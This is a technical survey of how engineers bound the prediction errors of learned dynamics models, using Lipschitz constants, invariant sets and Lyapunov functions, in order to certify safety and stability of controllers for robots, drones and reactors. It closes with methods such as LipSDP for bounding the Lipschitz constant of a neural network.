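# Lipschitz error bounds and system-theoretic guarantees for controllers that use learned dynamics models

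## What has to be guaranteed when the model of a system is learned

A controller is a rule that steers a physical system, such as the brakes of a car or the rotors of a drone. Many controllers choose their actions using a model, a mathematical function that predicts how the system will respond. Engineers used to derive such models from physics and adjust a few coefficients by measurement. Over the past decade they have increasingly fitted the model, or the part of it that physics leaves unexplained, to recorded data, often with a neural network. This helps most where the physics is hard to write down accurately, as with tyres on gravel. But a fitted function comes with no bound on its error. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) lists robotics, autonomous systems, aerospace and energy management as fields where this matters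 most, because an unsafe control action there can be catastrophic.

Testing alone can rarely show that a safety-critical system is safe enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, cite the standard of commercial aviation, where an "extremely improbable" failure is one that occurs about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme flies that long, so a certificate for such a system has to rest at least partly on proof. If the system uses a learned model, the proof needs some bound on the model's errors.

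### The plant and the learned model

Control engineers call the real physical system the *plant*, even when it is an aircraft. Its *state* x is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, determines what happens next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. The *input* u is whatever the controller can choose within the limits of the hardware, here how hard to brake or accelerate. Time runs in short steps, and x⁺ stands for the state one step later. The plant obeys some rule x⁺ = f(x, u) that nobody knows exactly. A *learned model* g is a function fitted to data that predicts x⁺ from x and u. Since the prediction is never quite right, one writes

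x⁺ = g(x, u) + w

and lets w collect the model error together with outside disturbances such as wind. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, follow this convention in their tutorial on the field. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, also write the plant as a model plus a mismatch, and they let the set of possible mismatches vary with x and u. That freedom is useful for learned models, which tend to be accurate near their training data and poor elsewhere.

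The equation holds for any g, however bad, because w absorbs the difference. It constrains g only when combined with a *one-step error bound* w̄, which the size of w never exceeds on a stated region of states and inputs. Training does not supply this bound, because the usual objective is the mean-squared error over recorded transitions, whereas a certificate needs the worst-case error over every point the plant might visit. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a small part of the region. A controller that searches for the best predicted outcome may even steer towards that part if the error there makes the plan look better than it is.

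A controller has to behave well for as long as it runs, so a bound on the model's one-step error is not enough to guarantee the plant's behavior. An error in the first step shifts the starting point of the second.

### Why meeting the constraints now is not enough

Safety requirements are usually written as constraints, such as staying clear of a wall or keeping the temperature below a limit. For a certificate, *safety* means that the plant meets its constraints at all future times. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference between meeting a constraint now and being safe with a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit the wall, but it is not safe because it can no longer avoid a collision.

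A car at speed v whose brakes can slow it by at most ū metres per second each second needs v/ū seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2ū). With ū = 8, a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres, and two feet is enough only below about 7 miles per hour. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on mobile robots, applies the same calculation to a robot approaching a wall. The constraint is satisfied wherever the distance p to the wall is non-negative, but the robot can stay out of the wall forever from only some of those states. If it is approaching at speed v, p must be at least v²/(2ū). The remaining states that satisfy the constraint are inevitable collisions, in which the robot has not yet touched the wall but no input can stop it from doing so.

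An *invariant set* makes this precise. It is a set of states that trajectories never leave once inside. If such a set lies wholly within the constraints, then a plant that starts in it is safe for good, and nobody has to simulate the future to know it. Whether a set is invariant depends on the controller as well as on the plant, as Hobbs and colleagues stress: the 125 metres protect a driver who brakes and do nothing for one who doesn't. Where the input is still open, the right question is whether *some* allowed input keeps the state inside. The largest set within the constraints that passes this test is the maximal safe set, and no certificate can honestly cover more. (Barrier functions, which prove invariance by a one-step condition, and safety filters, which correct unsafe inputs, both build on this idea.)

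Model error moves the edge of the safe set. Suppose the learned model was trained only on dry asphalt and predicts ū = 8, while the wet road allows only 5. The true braking distance is then 200 metres. At 150 metres, the model places the car inside the safe set, but the car is already outside the true one. Hobbs and colleagues state that when the real system deviates significantly from its model, safety guarantees derived from the model are invalid. The safe set must therefore be invariant for every w that the error bound permits. This makes the set smaller, but its guarantee then covers the real system as long as the model error stays within the bound.

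The strength of the guarantee also varies. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, distinguishes constraints that the system always satisfies, constraints that it satisfies with a stated probability, and constraints that the design merely encourages. Adding a penalty for violations to the training objective only encourages the system to satisfy a constraint and does not guarantee that it will.

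### Stability and Lyapunov functions

Safety means that the state never enters a forbidden region. An equilibrium is a state at which the system stays if left undisturbed. It is *stable* if trajectories that start close to it stay close, and *asymptotically stable* if they also converge to it. Neither safety nor stability implies the other. A car that circles a track forever within its lane is safe but never converges to an equilibrium, while a drone can be stable about its hovering point and still hit a wall on the way there.

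The standard proof of stability uses a *Lyapunov function* V, a scalar function of the state that decreases along trajectories, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. V is zero at the equilibrium, grows with distance from it, and satisfies V(x⁺) < V(x) at every other state x in some neighbourhood, where x⁺ is the next state. The method is useful because this condition involves only one step at a time, so a proof can check it state by state without solving for a trajectory.

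For the scalar system x⁺ = 0.5x, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value. With a model error w, where |w| ≤ w̄, the system becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + w. The state then need not converge to zero, but each step halves the effect of earlier errors before adding a new one, so their combined effect never exceeds 2w̄. Schoellig and colleagues give the general form of this behaviour, called input-to-state stability, in which the effect of the initial state fades and the size of the disturbance limits what remains.

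The example also connects stability to safety. Let the constraint be |x| ≤ 1. If w̄ is at most 0.5, any state that satisfies the constraint moves to a state of size at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the constraint set is invariant despite the error. If w̄ is larger, this bound exceeds 1 for states at the edge and no longer guarantees invariance. More generally, when there is no error, every set of the form "all states with V(x) ≤ c" that fits inside the region where V falls is invariant, because V cannot rise.

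### The Lipschitz constant

Data describe the plant only at the points where it was measured. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) states that learning safely is in general impossible without further assumptions, and it adopts the most common one, that the dynamics cannot change arbitrarily fast.

The *Lipschitz constant* L of a function h is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. Formally, it is the smallest number for which

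‖h(z₁) − h(z₂)‖ ≤ L ‖z₁ − z₂‖

holds for every pair of points z₁, z₂ in a chosen region, where the double bars stand for a chosen norm, a way of measuring the size of a vector. For h(z) = 3z the constant is 3. For a single linear layer of a neural network, which multiplies its input by a matrix, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the constant as the spectral norm of that matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's ordinary length.

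A Lipschitz constant depends on the region and on which pairs of points are compared. The function h(z) = z² has the constant 2 on the interval from 0 to 1, 20 on the interval from 0 to 10, and no finite constant on the whole line. The phrase "local Lipschitz constant" is ambiguous about the pairs. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) compares every point of the region with one fixed nominal input instead of comparing all pairs. For z² between −1 and 1, with 0 as the nominal input, that definition yields 1, while comparing all pairs yields 2. A certificate that applies the smaller constant to two arbitrary points is invalid because the function can change by more than that constant allows.

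The choice of norm can also determine whether an error bound grows or shrinks. Consider the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + x₂, 0.5x₂). If we measure a vector by its largest absolute entry, the Lipschitz constant is 1.5, so a small error might grow by half in one step. If we instead use the larger of |x₁| and 4|x₂|, which amounts to changing the units of the second entry, the constant is 0.75 and the bound shrinks at each step. Weighted versions of the largest-entry and sum-of-entries norms are easy to compute with, but Kuang and Lin (2026) prove in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* that they reveal this shrinking for only some stable linear systems with two states. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) includes the norm and the input set in its symbol for the constant, which would be good practice in any certificate.

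### Three constants that are easy to confuse

In papers on learned models, "the Lipschitz constant" can refer to the constant of at least three different functions, and confusing them is probably the easiest way to misread a certificate.

| Constant | Function | What it limits | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_f | the plant, alone or with its feedback | growth of the gap between two trajectories | physics, or measurements on the plant |
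| L_g | the learned model | change in the prediction when its input changes | the network's weights |
| L_(f−g) | plant minus learned model | change in the model error between a measured point and a new one | measurements on the plant, compared with predictions |

The plant's Lipschitz constant limits how fast errors can grow. If it is 1.2, the distance between two trajectories that receive the same inputs can grow by up to 20 per cent at each step. For example, if the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u and the same u is applied to two different states, u cancels from their difference, which is multiplied by the open-loop constant, 1.2. If each trajectory instead has its own feedback u = −0.7x, the difference is multiplied by the closed-loop constant, 0.5. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) observes that earlier work left it unclear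 which constant belongs in the error bound, and argues that the open-loop one does whenever both trajectories receive the same input, even if a feedback law computed that input from one of them.

The network's Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive its prediction is to its input. One can compute the constant, or at least bound it, from the weights alone, so it does not measure accuracy. A network that always outputs zero has a constant of 0, however wrong its predictions are. The network's constant can replace the plant's in the argument that bounds error growth, provided that the error bound w̄ holds at the states the plant actually visits.

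The method in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) relies on the Lipschitz constant of the model error, L_(f−g), to bound the error at points outside the training data. The error, which is the gap between the plant and the model's prediction, is known at each training point. At a new point, it can exceed the known error by at most L_(f−g) times the distance between the two points. With a measured error of 0.02, a constant of 0.1 and a distance of 0.5, the error is at most 0.07. The constant is valid only in the region where it was established, and Knuth and colleagues note that it can be larger outside that region.

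Suppose the plant is f(x) = 1.5x + 0.1 sin x and the learned model is g(x) = 1.5x. The Lipschitz constants are 1.6 for the plant, 1.5 for the model and 0.1 for the error. The error's constant never exceeds the sum of the other two, so that sum could be used instead of estimating it, but the sum is 3.1, which is 31 times too large and would be about as large if the model had learned nothing useful. A small error constant doesn't guarantee a small error. A model that is off by 5 everywhere has an error constant of 0, so the bound must also include the measured error.

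### Two ways to certify

The Lipschitz approach derives the whole guarantee from Lipschitz constants. L_(f−g) turns errors measured at data points into a one-step bound w̄, and the constant of the plant or of the model then limits how much that error can grow over the following steps. The main advantage of this approach is that it needs only one assumption, that the functions involved cannot change faster than a known rate, and does not require designing a stabilising feedback or proving stability. Köhler and colleagues note that such bounds are simple to apply but become very conservative over long prediction horizons.

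The system-theoretic approach starts from a property of trajectories, such as stability or the invariance of a set. The best reason to use it is that the effect of past errors fades in many controlled systems, such as x⁺ = 0.5x + w, and a bound that uses this fact can stay finite however long the controller runs. In *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026), a constant in the analysis grows exponentially with the prediction horizon under a Lipschitz assumption alone, but is independent of the horizon under incremental stability, the property that neighbouring trajectories converge to each other. The approach requires a proof that the plant itself has the property, since a model can be stable when the plant is not.

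The two approaches can be combined. The system-theoretic approach starts from some w̄, which often comes from a Lipschitz constant. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) defines the safe set as the largest set that a controller can keep invariant under every permitted model error, so a tighter error bound makes the safe set less conservative. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) trains a neural network as the Lyapunov function of a plant with unknown equations, and uses the Lipschitz continuity of both the plant and the network to establish from sampled data that the function is valid.

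## Bounding the one-step prediction error from data

Both ways of certifying a controller require a one-step error bound w̄, which for a learned model must be based on measurements of the plant. The size of the model error at a state-input pair z is e(z) = ‖f(z) − g(z)‖. Running the plant for one step from z_i and comparing the outcome with the prediction gives e(z_i). N such steps give the error at N points, but the certificate requires a bound on e(z) throughout a region D.

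### From measured errors to a bound on the whole region

Write L_e for L_(f−g), the Lipschitz constant of the model error, here on D. As before, the error at a point z exceeds the measured error at a sample z_i by at most L_e times the distance between them:

e(z) ≤ e(z_i) + L_e‖z − z_i‖

Every sample supplies such an inequality and all of them hold at once, so the smallest right-hand side is still a valid bound:

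e(z) ≤ min_i [ e(z_i) + L_e‖z − z_i‖ ]

Many designs use a single number for the whole region. Let e_max be the largest measured error and let b be the *covering radius* of the data, the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest sample. Every z then has a sample within b, which gives

w̄ = e_max + L_e b

Knuth and colleagues use this form. In their one-dimensional example, on the interval from −1 to 2, the largest training error is 0.1161, the covering radius is 0.3633 and the Lipschitz constant is 0.1919, so w̄ is about 0.186. The gaps between samples account for more than a third of that.

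The constant bound w̄ is looser than the pointwise bound. For example, with samples at 0 and 1, errors of 0.02 and 0.04, and L_e = 0.1, the pointwise bound peaks at 0.08, at z = 0.6, while w̄ is 0.09. The difference can be much larger for a model that is accurate almost everywhere but poor in one corner, because w̄ applies the corner's error to the whole region. An engineer can avoid this by letting the bound vary with z or by removing that corner from D.

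### Why a cleverer analysis does not help

Call the pointwise bound U(z). It has two properties that together settle how good it is.

- Each term e(z_i) + L_e‖z − z_i‖ changes at a rate of at most L_e, and so does the smallest of several such terms. U therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_e.
- At a sample z_j, the term for that sample equals e(z_j). No other term can be smaller, because the measured errors themselves obey the Lipschitz inequality. U therefore agrees with every measurement.

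No bound smaller than U can be guaranteed from the N measured error sizes and L_e alone. A plant equal to g(z) + U(z)v, where v is a fixed unit vector, has a model error of size U(z) everywhere. This error matches all N measured sizes and changes no faster than L_e allows, so any smaller bound would be false for this plant. U is called the McShane extension of the data.

The argument discards the direction of the error, so its bound can be looser than necessary. If a model with a single output has an error of +0.02 at 0 and −0.02 at 1, and L_e is 0.04, the error must change linearly between the two points and is zero halfway. The bound on the error's size is 0.04 there. Using the same construction to bound the signed error from above and below gives the correct value of zero. For a single output, these are the tightest bounds that follow from the Lipschitz assumption.

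To reach U, the error would have to climb at its maximum rate away from every sample and peak between samples. Few real plants behave this way, so the guaranteed bound usually exceeds the worst error that can occur. This excess is called *conservatism*, and it comes from the Lipschitz assumption rather than from careless analysis. An engineer who finds w̄ too large needs more samples, a model whose error changes more slowly, or an assumption that restricts the plant's behavior more than a maximum slope does.

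### What covering costs

Suppose the domain is the unit cube, distance is the largest coordinate difference, and the error has Lipschitz constant L_e = 2. To guarantee that the error grows by at most 0.05 between samples, every point must lie within 0.05/2 = 0.025 of a sample. Each sample then covers an interval of length 0.05 along each axis, so a grid needs at least 20 points per axis, and 20 are enough. The total is 20^d samples, where d is the number of states plus the number of inputs.

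| Dimension of z | Samples if L_e = 2 | Samples if L_e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 100 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 2.56 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ |

At 100 measurements a second, 160,000 samples take under half an hour and 2.56 × 10¹⁰ take about eight years. These times assume that someone can put the plant into every state on the grid, including those next to the wall. In the Euclidean norm, the corner of a grid cell is √d times as far from its centre as in the max norm, where d is the dimension, so the same L_e requires even more samples.

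The right-hand column shows the benefit of a better model. Halving L_e divides the number of samples by 2^d, a factor of 256 in eight dimensions. Ordinary training does not aim for a small L_e, because the mean-squared error penalises the size of the error and not its slope. Even so, Knuth and colleagues report that ordinary training brought L_e below 1 in their experiments.

### Estimating the constant from samples

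The bounds so far assume that L_e is known, but in practice it isn't, because it depends on the unknown plant. A simple estimate is the largest value of ‖(f − g)(z₁) − (f − g)(z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖ over sampled pairs. This estimate can be too low but never too high, because L_e is the largest value of the same ratio over *all* pairs in the region. A safety bound that uses it may therefore understate the prediction error.

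The Lipschitz constant estimated from sampled slopes can be zero even when the true constant is large. Suppose the error is zero on the interval from 0 to 1, except for a triangular bump 0.01 wide and 0.05 high, so the true constant is 10. Fifty random samples all miss the bump about 60 per cent of the time. When they do, every sampled slope is zero and the formula for w̄ gives a bound of zero.

Knuth and colleagues correct for the shortfall with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw a batch of random pairs, compute all the slopes and keep the largest, then repeat this for many batches. If the distribution of the largest slope converges as the batches grow, it approaches one of three standard shapes. Only one of these, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper endpoint, and if the maxima follow it, that endpoint is the Lipschitz constant. The method fits this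 distribution to the maxima, takes its upper endpoint and adds a margin proportional to the standard error of the fit. A chosen probability ρ sets the margin, which is 1.96 standard errors at ρ = 0.975, the value used in the experiments. If a goodness-of-fit test rejects the fitted distribution at the 5 per cent level, the method reports failure.

This is much better than the raw maximum, but it rests on several assumptions:

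- The samples must be independent draws from the whole region. Points recorded along a trajectory are not.
- The probability ρ is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches.
- Passing the test means that the maxima did not contradict the curve, which is weaker than showing that they follow it. The fit extrapolates from slopes that the samples did show, so it cannot detect a bump that all of them missed.
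- The plant must be deterministic. If sensor noise can shift each measured error by 0.001, two samples 0.0001 apart may show a slope of 20 from noise alone. (Gaussian-process, conformal and ensemble bounds, which treat uncertainty statistically, belong with the checks on the real system.)

The stated probability also does not seem to account for a selection effect. The algorithm enlarges the region step by step, re-estimates L_e each time, and stops once the resulting error bound is small enough, so it is more likely to stop when the estimate is too low.

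The full method estimates three constants, one for the error and two for parts of the learned model, so Knuth and colleagues put the probability that all three estimates are valid at ρ³, or about 0.93 here. This probability does not fall as the controller runs, because the guarantee holds for all time if the estimates are valid. Many other probabilistic methods give a separate probability for each trajectory.

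### Planning only where the bound holds

The error bound w̄ is valid only inside D, so the plan must stay there. Knuth and colleagues discard training points where the model's error is unusually large, then define D, which they call the trusted domain, as the union of balls of radius r around the remaining points. Since the plant can land up to w̄ away from the predicted state, the plan must also stay at least w̄ from the edge of D.

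That check is easy if r exceeds w̄, because any planned point within r − w̄ of a single training point then passes. No point of D lies farther than r from a training point, so w̄ is at most e_max + L_e r, and r exceeds w̄ whenever

r > e_max / (1 − L_e)

This requires L_e < 1. Otherwise, the error bound can grow at least as fast as the balls, so enlarging them does not help, and the algorithm reports failure.

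Staying in D limits the error of each step, but the errors could still add up. To prevent this, the method uses a learned model of the form g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u, which is linear in the input. Suppose the plan runs through the states x₁, x₂ and so on, and the plant arrives at a state x̃₁ within w̄ of x₁. The controller solves

g₀(x̃₁) + g₁(x̃₁)u = x₂

for u. With that input the model predicts an exact arrival at x₂, and the plant again misses by at most w̄. The gap between plan and plant thus never exceeds w̄, however long the plan is.

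The equation has a solution for every target only if there are at least as many inputs as states. The solution must also stay within the actuator limits, and the planner has to verify this in advance, when the plant could end up anywhere within w̄ of x₁. The Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁ bound how much the equation can change over that distance, and therefore how far the corrected input can be from the planned one. The planner uses this bound to exclude any step that might need an input beyond the limits.

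Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a two-state example, a six-state quadrotor and a seven-joint industrial robot arm. The baseline was the same kind of planner without the checks on the trusted domain or the feedback. To favor the baseline in the comparison of tracking errors, they also ran it with a model trained on all the data and counted the better of the two results.

| System | Samples for training, and for L_e | Estimate of L_e | w̄ | Worst tracking error | Baseline's worst |
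|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example | 9,000 and 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor | 9 million and 1 million | 0.216 | 0.134 | 0.011 | 153.26 |
| Arm, free space | 2,475 and 275 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |
| Arm, around a table | 15,266 and 1,696 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.107 | hit the table |

(For the quadrotor's worst tracking error, the text of the paper gives 0.011 and its table 0.008.)

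Under this feedback, the tracking error at each step equals the one-step model error, so comparing the bound w̄ with the worst tracking error shows directly how conservative the bound is. For the quadrotor, the bound is about 12 times the worst error in 100 runs. For the arm around the table, it is only 4 per cent above the worst error in 20 runs. That margin is uncomfortably small, because the bound rests on an estimated constant and the true worst-case error is at least as large as the worst error observed.

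The baseline failed even though its model was good where it had data. On the quadrotor, whose training positions spanned two units in each direction, the baseline missed its plan by an average of 10.59 with feedback and 4.29 without it. Feedback increased the error because it relied on a model that was badly wrong in the places the plan had led to. With obstacles present, a baseline plan ended in a collision, while none of the plans from 500 runs of the full method did. Feedback also matters for the full method, which missed its plans by an average of 12.84 without it in the two-state example.

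The requirement on inputs is the main obstacle to applying this to hardware. The quadrotor in the test takes six velocity commands for its six states, whereas a real one has four rotors and cannot move in all those directions independently. For the arm, Knuth and colleagues estimated the steepest slope of the error from only 275 points in a 14-dimensional space of states and inputs, and those points apparently came from the same recorded and perturbed expert motions as the training data. When planning the arm's motion around the table, the planner checked for collisions at random configurations within w̄ of the plan, which they acknowledge is not guaranteed to find every collision.

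### Using the constants of plant and model separately

One can avoid estimating L_e by using the sum of the plant's and the model's constants, L_f + L_g, in its place. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, take this route for networks that predict the state's rate of change instead of the next state. They assume that L_f is known, compute a bound on L_g from the network's weights, and arrive at

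w̄ = L_f b + e_max + L_g b

If L_f is correct, the result holds with certainty and needs no statistical argument, but the constant is much larger. For a wheeled robot that follows a path, the paper uses 45 for L_f and 108 for L_g, so the constant that multiplies the covering radius is 153. The largest measured error is 0.007 and the covering radius is 0.0001, which gives a w̄ of 0.0223. More than two thirds of this bound still comes from the gaps between data points.

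A model error of 0.0223 is barely small enough for the stability proof. The proof uses a Lyapunov function whose slope is at most 4.43, so the error can change the function's rate of decrease by at most 4.43 × 0.0223 ≈ 0.099. The function must decrease at a rate of at least 0.1 on the learned model, which leaves a guaranteed rate of only about 0.001 on the plant.

A covering radius of 0.0001 also requires a very large number of samples. Comparing areas, a two-dimensional disc of radius 0.8 needs at least 64 million, and the input adds another dimension. Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples for another example, an oscillator with two states and no input. They tested the method only on low-dimensional systems and name higher dimensions as an open problem.

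They point out that the samples used to certify the model need not be the ones used to train it, since the argument requires only a known error at each sample. Training on a modest set and then evaluating the finished network on a far larger one shrinks b without slowing training.

### A case where covering was feasible

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, carried out a complete cover for a system with four states. Their learned function is the controller, not a model of the plant. *Model predictive control* (MPC) repeatedly optimises a predicted trajectory over a finite horizon and applies its first input. Because the optimisation is slow, they trained a network to map the state directly to the input MPC would choose. On a simulated chemical reactor, this cut the mean computing time per step from 20.73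 to 0.59 milliseconds.

The bound has the same form as before, with the MPC law in place of the plant. The MPC design tolerates input errors of up to 0.05, a tenth of the input range. Allowing 0.01 for errors at the training points leaves 0.04 for the additional error between them. The Lipschitz constants are 3.15 for the MPC law and 3.5 for the network, so the covering radius can be at most 0.04/(3.15 + 3.5) ≈ 0.0060.

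An initial grid of 21 points per axis, or 21⁴ = 194,481 in all, served only to find the feasible states, those from which MPC can meet its constraints. Of these points, 60,626 were feasible. The cover itself needed 6,417,883 points, which agrees with a rough count. In four dimensions, a radius of 0.0060 takes about 67 grid points per axis, or some 20 million for the full box of permitted states, and the feasible set fills a little under a third of the box.

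Collecting six million samples was practical because each one only required evaluating the MPC law, which takes about 37 hours in total on a laptop at the reported mean time per evaluation. If each sample had instead been a half-minute step of the reactor, collecting the data would have taken about six years, even if the reactor could jump to any state on the grid. So the case is poor evidence that one can cover a plant's dynamics with samples in the same way. The certificate covers the mismatch between the network and the MPC law, but any mismatch between the plant and the model inside the MPC must be accounted for separately.

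Over 16,000 closed-loop evaluations, the network's largest error was 0.00086, about a fifty-eighth of its bound of 0.05. The number of points needed doesn't depend only on the number of states. A second example, a drone moving vertically with just two states, needed 1,231,052 points because the two constants were 20 and 25 and the region was large.

The Lipschitz constant of the MPC law is the weakest part of the bound. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it by finite differences at 10,000 points, again taking the steepest sampled slope, but without a statistical correction. The law may also fail to be Lipschitz where the set of active constraints changes. Their theorem therefore requires every state to have a nearby sample within the same smooth piece of the law, and they note that covering the state space finely enough with samples does not by itself ensure this.

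### Replacing the slope by a known form

A stronger assumption can remove the need for covering. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) assume that the rate of change of the plant's state is Aφ(x, u), where φ is a list of known functions and A is a matrix of unknown coefficients. For a pendulum, the list contains the angle, the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the applied torque.

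Collect T measured rates of change as the columns of a matrix X and the corresponding values of φ as the columns of Z. Then X = AZ + D, where D holds the unknown measurement errors. The estimate of A is XZ⁺, with Z⁺ the right inverse of Z, and it differs from A by exactly DZ⁺. The model error at any state and input is therefore DZ⁺φ(x, u), and its size satisfies

e(x, u) ≤ ‖D‖ ‖Z⁺φ(x, u)‖

The right-hand side can be computed once ‖D‖ is bounded. The formula does not include the distance to the nearest sample, and the data only need to give Z a right inverse, which requires at least as many samples as functions in the list. With exact measurements, the model error is zero. Hu and colleagues require their stability condition to hold for every matrix A consistent with the data, rather than reducing the formula to a single w̄.

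For the pendulum, they used 50 samples with an error of up to 0.01 in each measured component. Their bound on ‖D‖ assumes that every measurement has the maximum error, so it grows with the square root of the number of samples T, from 0.1 for 50 samples to about 0.45 for 1,000. They report that more data therefore made the condition harder to satisfy, but that they could still certify the controller with 1,000 samples. More data has the opposite effect on a Lipschitz cover, because extra samples can only shrink its gaps.

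The bound that needs fifty samples and the one that needs millions rest on different assumptions. The fifty-sample bound requires a list that includes every function in the plant's dynamics, though the list may also include others. An engineer can probably write this list for a pendulum built in a laboratory. For tyres on gravel the assumption is hard to defend, and a missing term small enough to pass for measurement error would invalidate the bound without leaving a visible trace in the data.

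## Computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network

An engineer can bound the learned model's constant L_g from the network's weights alone, and a tight bound can greatly reduce the data needed. In the wheeled-robot example of Zhou and colleagues, L_g was 108 and contributed almost half of the error bound w̄. If a tighter analysis had given 20 instead, a covering radius 2.4 times as large would have given the same w̄, requiring about a thirteenth of the samples in three dimensions.

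### The product of the layer norms

Each layer of a feedforward network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and then applies an *activation function* to every entry separately. (The last layer usually omits the activation.) A common activation, ReLU, replaces negative entries by zero and leaves the others alone. Adding a constant does not change the distance between two inputs, and ReLU never increases it, because its slope is 0 or 1. Only the matrices can stretch a distance, and each one does so by at most its spectral norm ‖W_i‖. For a network with N layers this gives the product bound

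L ≤ ‖W_N‖ × … × ‖W₁‖

The product of the layers' norms is quick to compute at any depth, but it is often far too large. Multiplying the norms amounts to assuming that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose a network has two layers with diagonal weight matrices W₁ = diag(2, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 2), with ReLU between them. Both norms are 2, so the product is 4. But the first layer doubles the first coordinate and the second divides it by ten, while the second coordinate is divided by ten and then doubled. Each coordinate changes by a factor of at most 0.2 overall, so the true constant is 0.2 and the bound is 20 times too large.

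The product bound can loosen by a further factor with every layer. For random ReLU networks with 40 neurons per layer, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reports a product bound of 24 for a network of 5 layers and 24,404 for one of 25. A tighter method gave upper bounds of 3.8 and 2.1 for the same two networks.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

A ReLU network is linear on each region of its input space where the same neurons stay active, meaning that their output is non-zero. Its slope on such a region is the norm of the product of the weight matrices, with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero. The Lipschitz constant on a convex set is the largest slope among the linear regions in that set. A network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns of active and inactive neurons, and determining which of them occur also takes a lot of computation.

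Xu and Sivaranjani, citing a 2018 result by Virmaux and Scaman, state that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. An algorithm that computed it in time polynomial in the network's size would therefore also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, SeqLip, an older method that searches over the slopes of the activations, took under three seconds on a network with 25 layers of 10 neurons but exceeded the ten-minute limit on one with 5 layers of 20.

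The exact Lipschitz constant can be computed for small networks. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that mixed-integer optimisation, which treats each neuron's state as a yes-or-no variable, gives the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region but takes considerable computation. For larger networks, a certificate has to use an upper bound.

### From activation slopes to a matrix inequality

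*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which still uses the weight matrices but does not search over activation patterns. Its only assumption about the activations is that their slopes lie between two known numbers, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU and tanh.

Consider one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by Δ. The values entering the activations differ by a = W₁Δ. Let s be the resulting difference in the values that leave them. Since s_i is between 0 and 1 times a_i for each neuron i,

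s_i (a_i − s_i) ≥ 0

This is a *quadratic constraint*, a quadratic inequality that the activation's inputs and outputs satisfy. The output of the network changes by W₂s. Now choose a weight λ_i ≥ 0 for each neuron and require, for every Δ and every s, that

‖W₂s‖² + 2 Σ λ_i s_i (a_i − s_i) ≤ L²‖Δ‖²

The sum is never negative in the real network, so removing it leaves the Lipschitz bound, ‖W₂s‖ ≤ L‖Δ‖. The requirement compares quadratic expressions for all Δ and s, so it is met exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Finding the weights that make L² smallest is a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves without getting stuck in a local minimum.

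In the two-layer example, the weights λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 4 give the exact Lipschitz constant. With these weights, the left-hand side for the first coordinate equals 0.04Δ₁² − 0.01(s₁ − 2Δ₁)², which is at most 0.04Δ₁². The second coordinate similarly gives at most 0.04Δ₂², so L² = 0.04 and L = 0.2. This result depends on weighting the neurons differently. A variant of LipSDP that needs less computation uses a single weight per layer, and its best bound on this example is 2.005, which is half the product bound but about ten times the exact value.

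LipSDP can also fail to improve on the product bound. One example is a network whose first layer maps a number x to the pair (x, −x) and applies ReLU, and whose second layer subtracts the second entry from the first. The network returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product bound is √2 × √2 = 2, and LipSDP also gives 2 because its constraints allow both neurons to have slope 1 at once, although at most one is active for any input.

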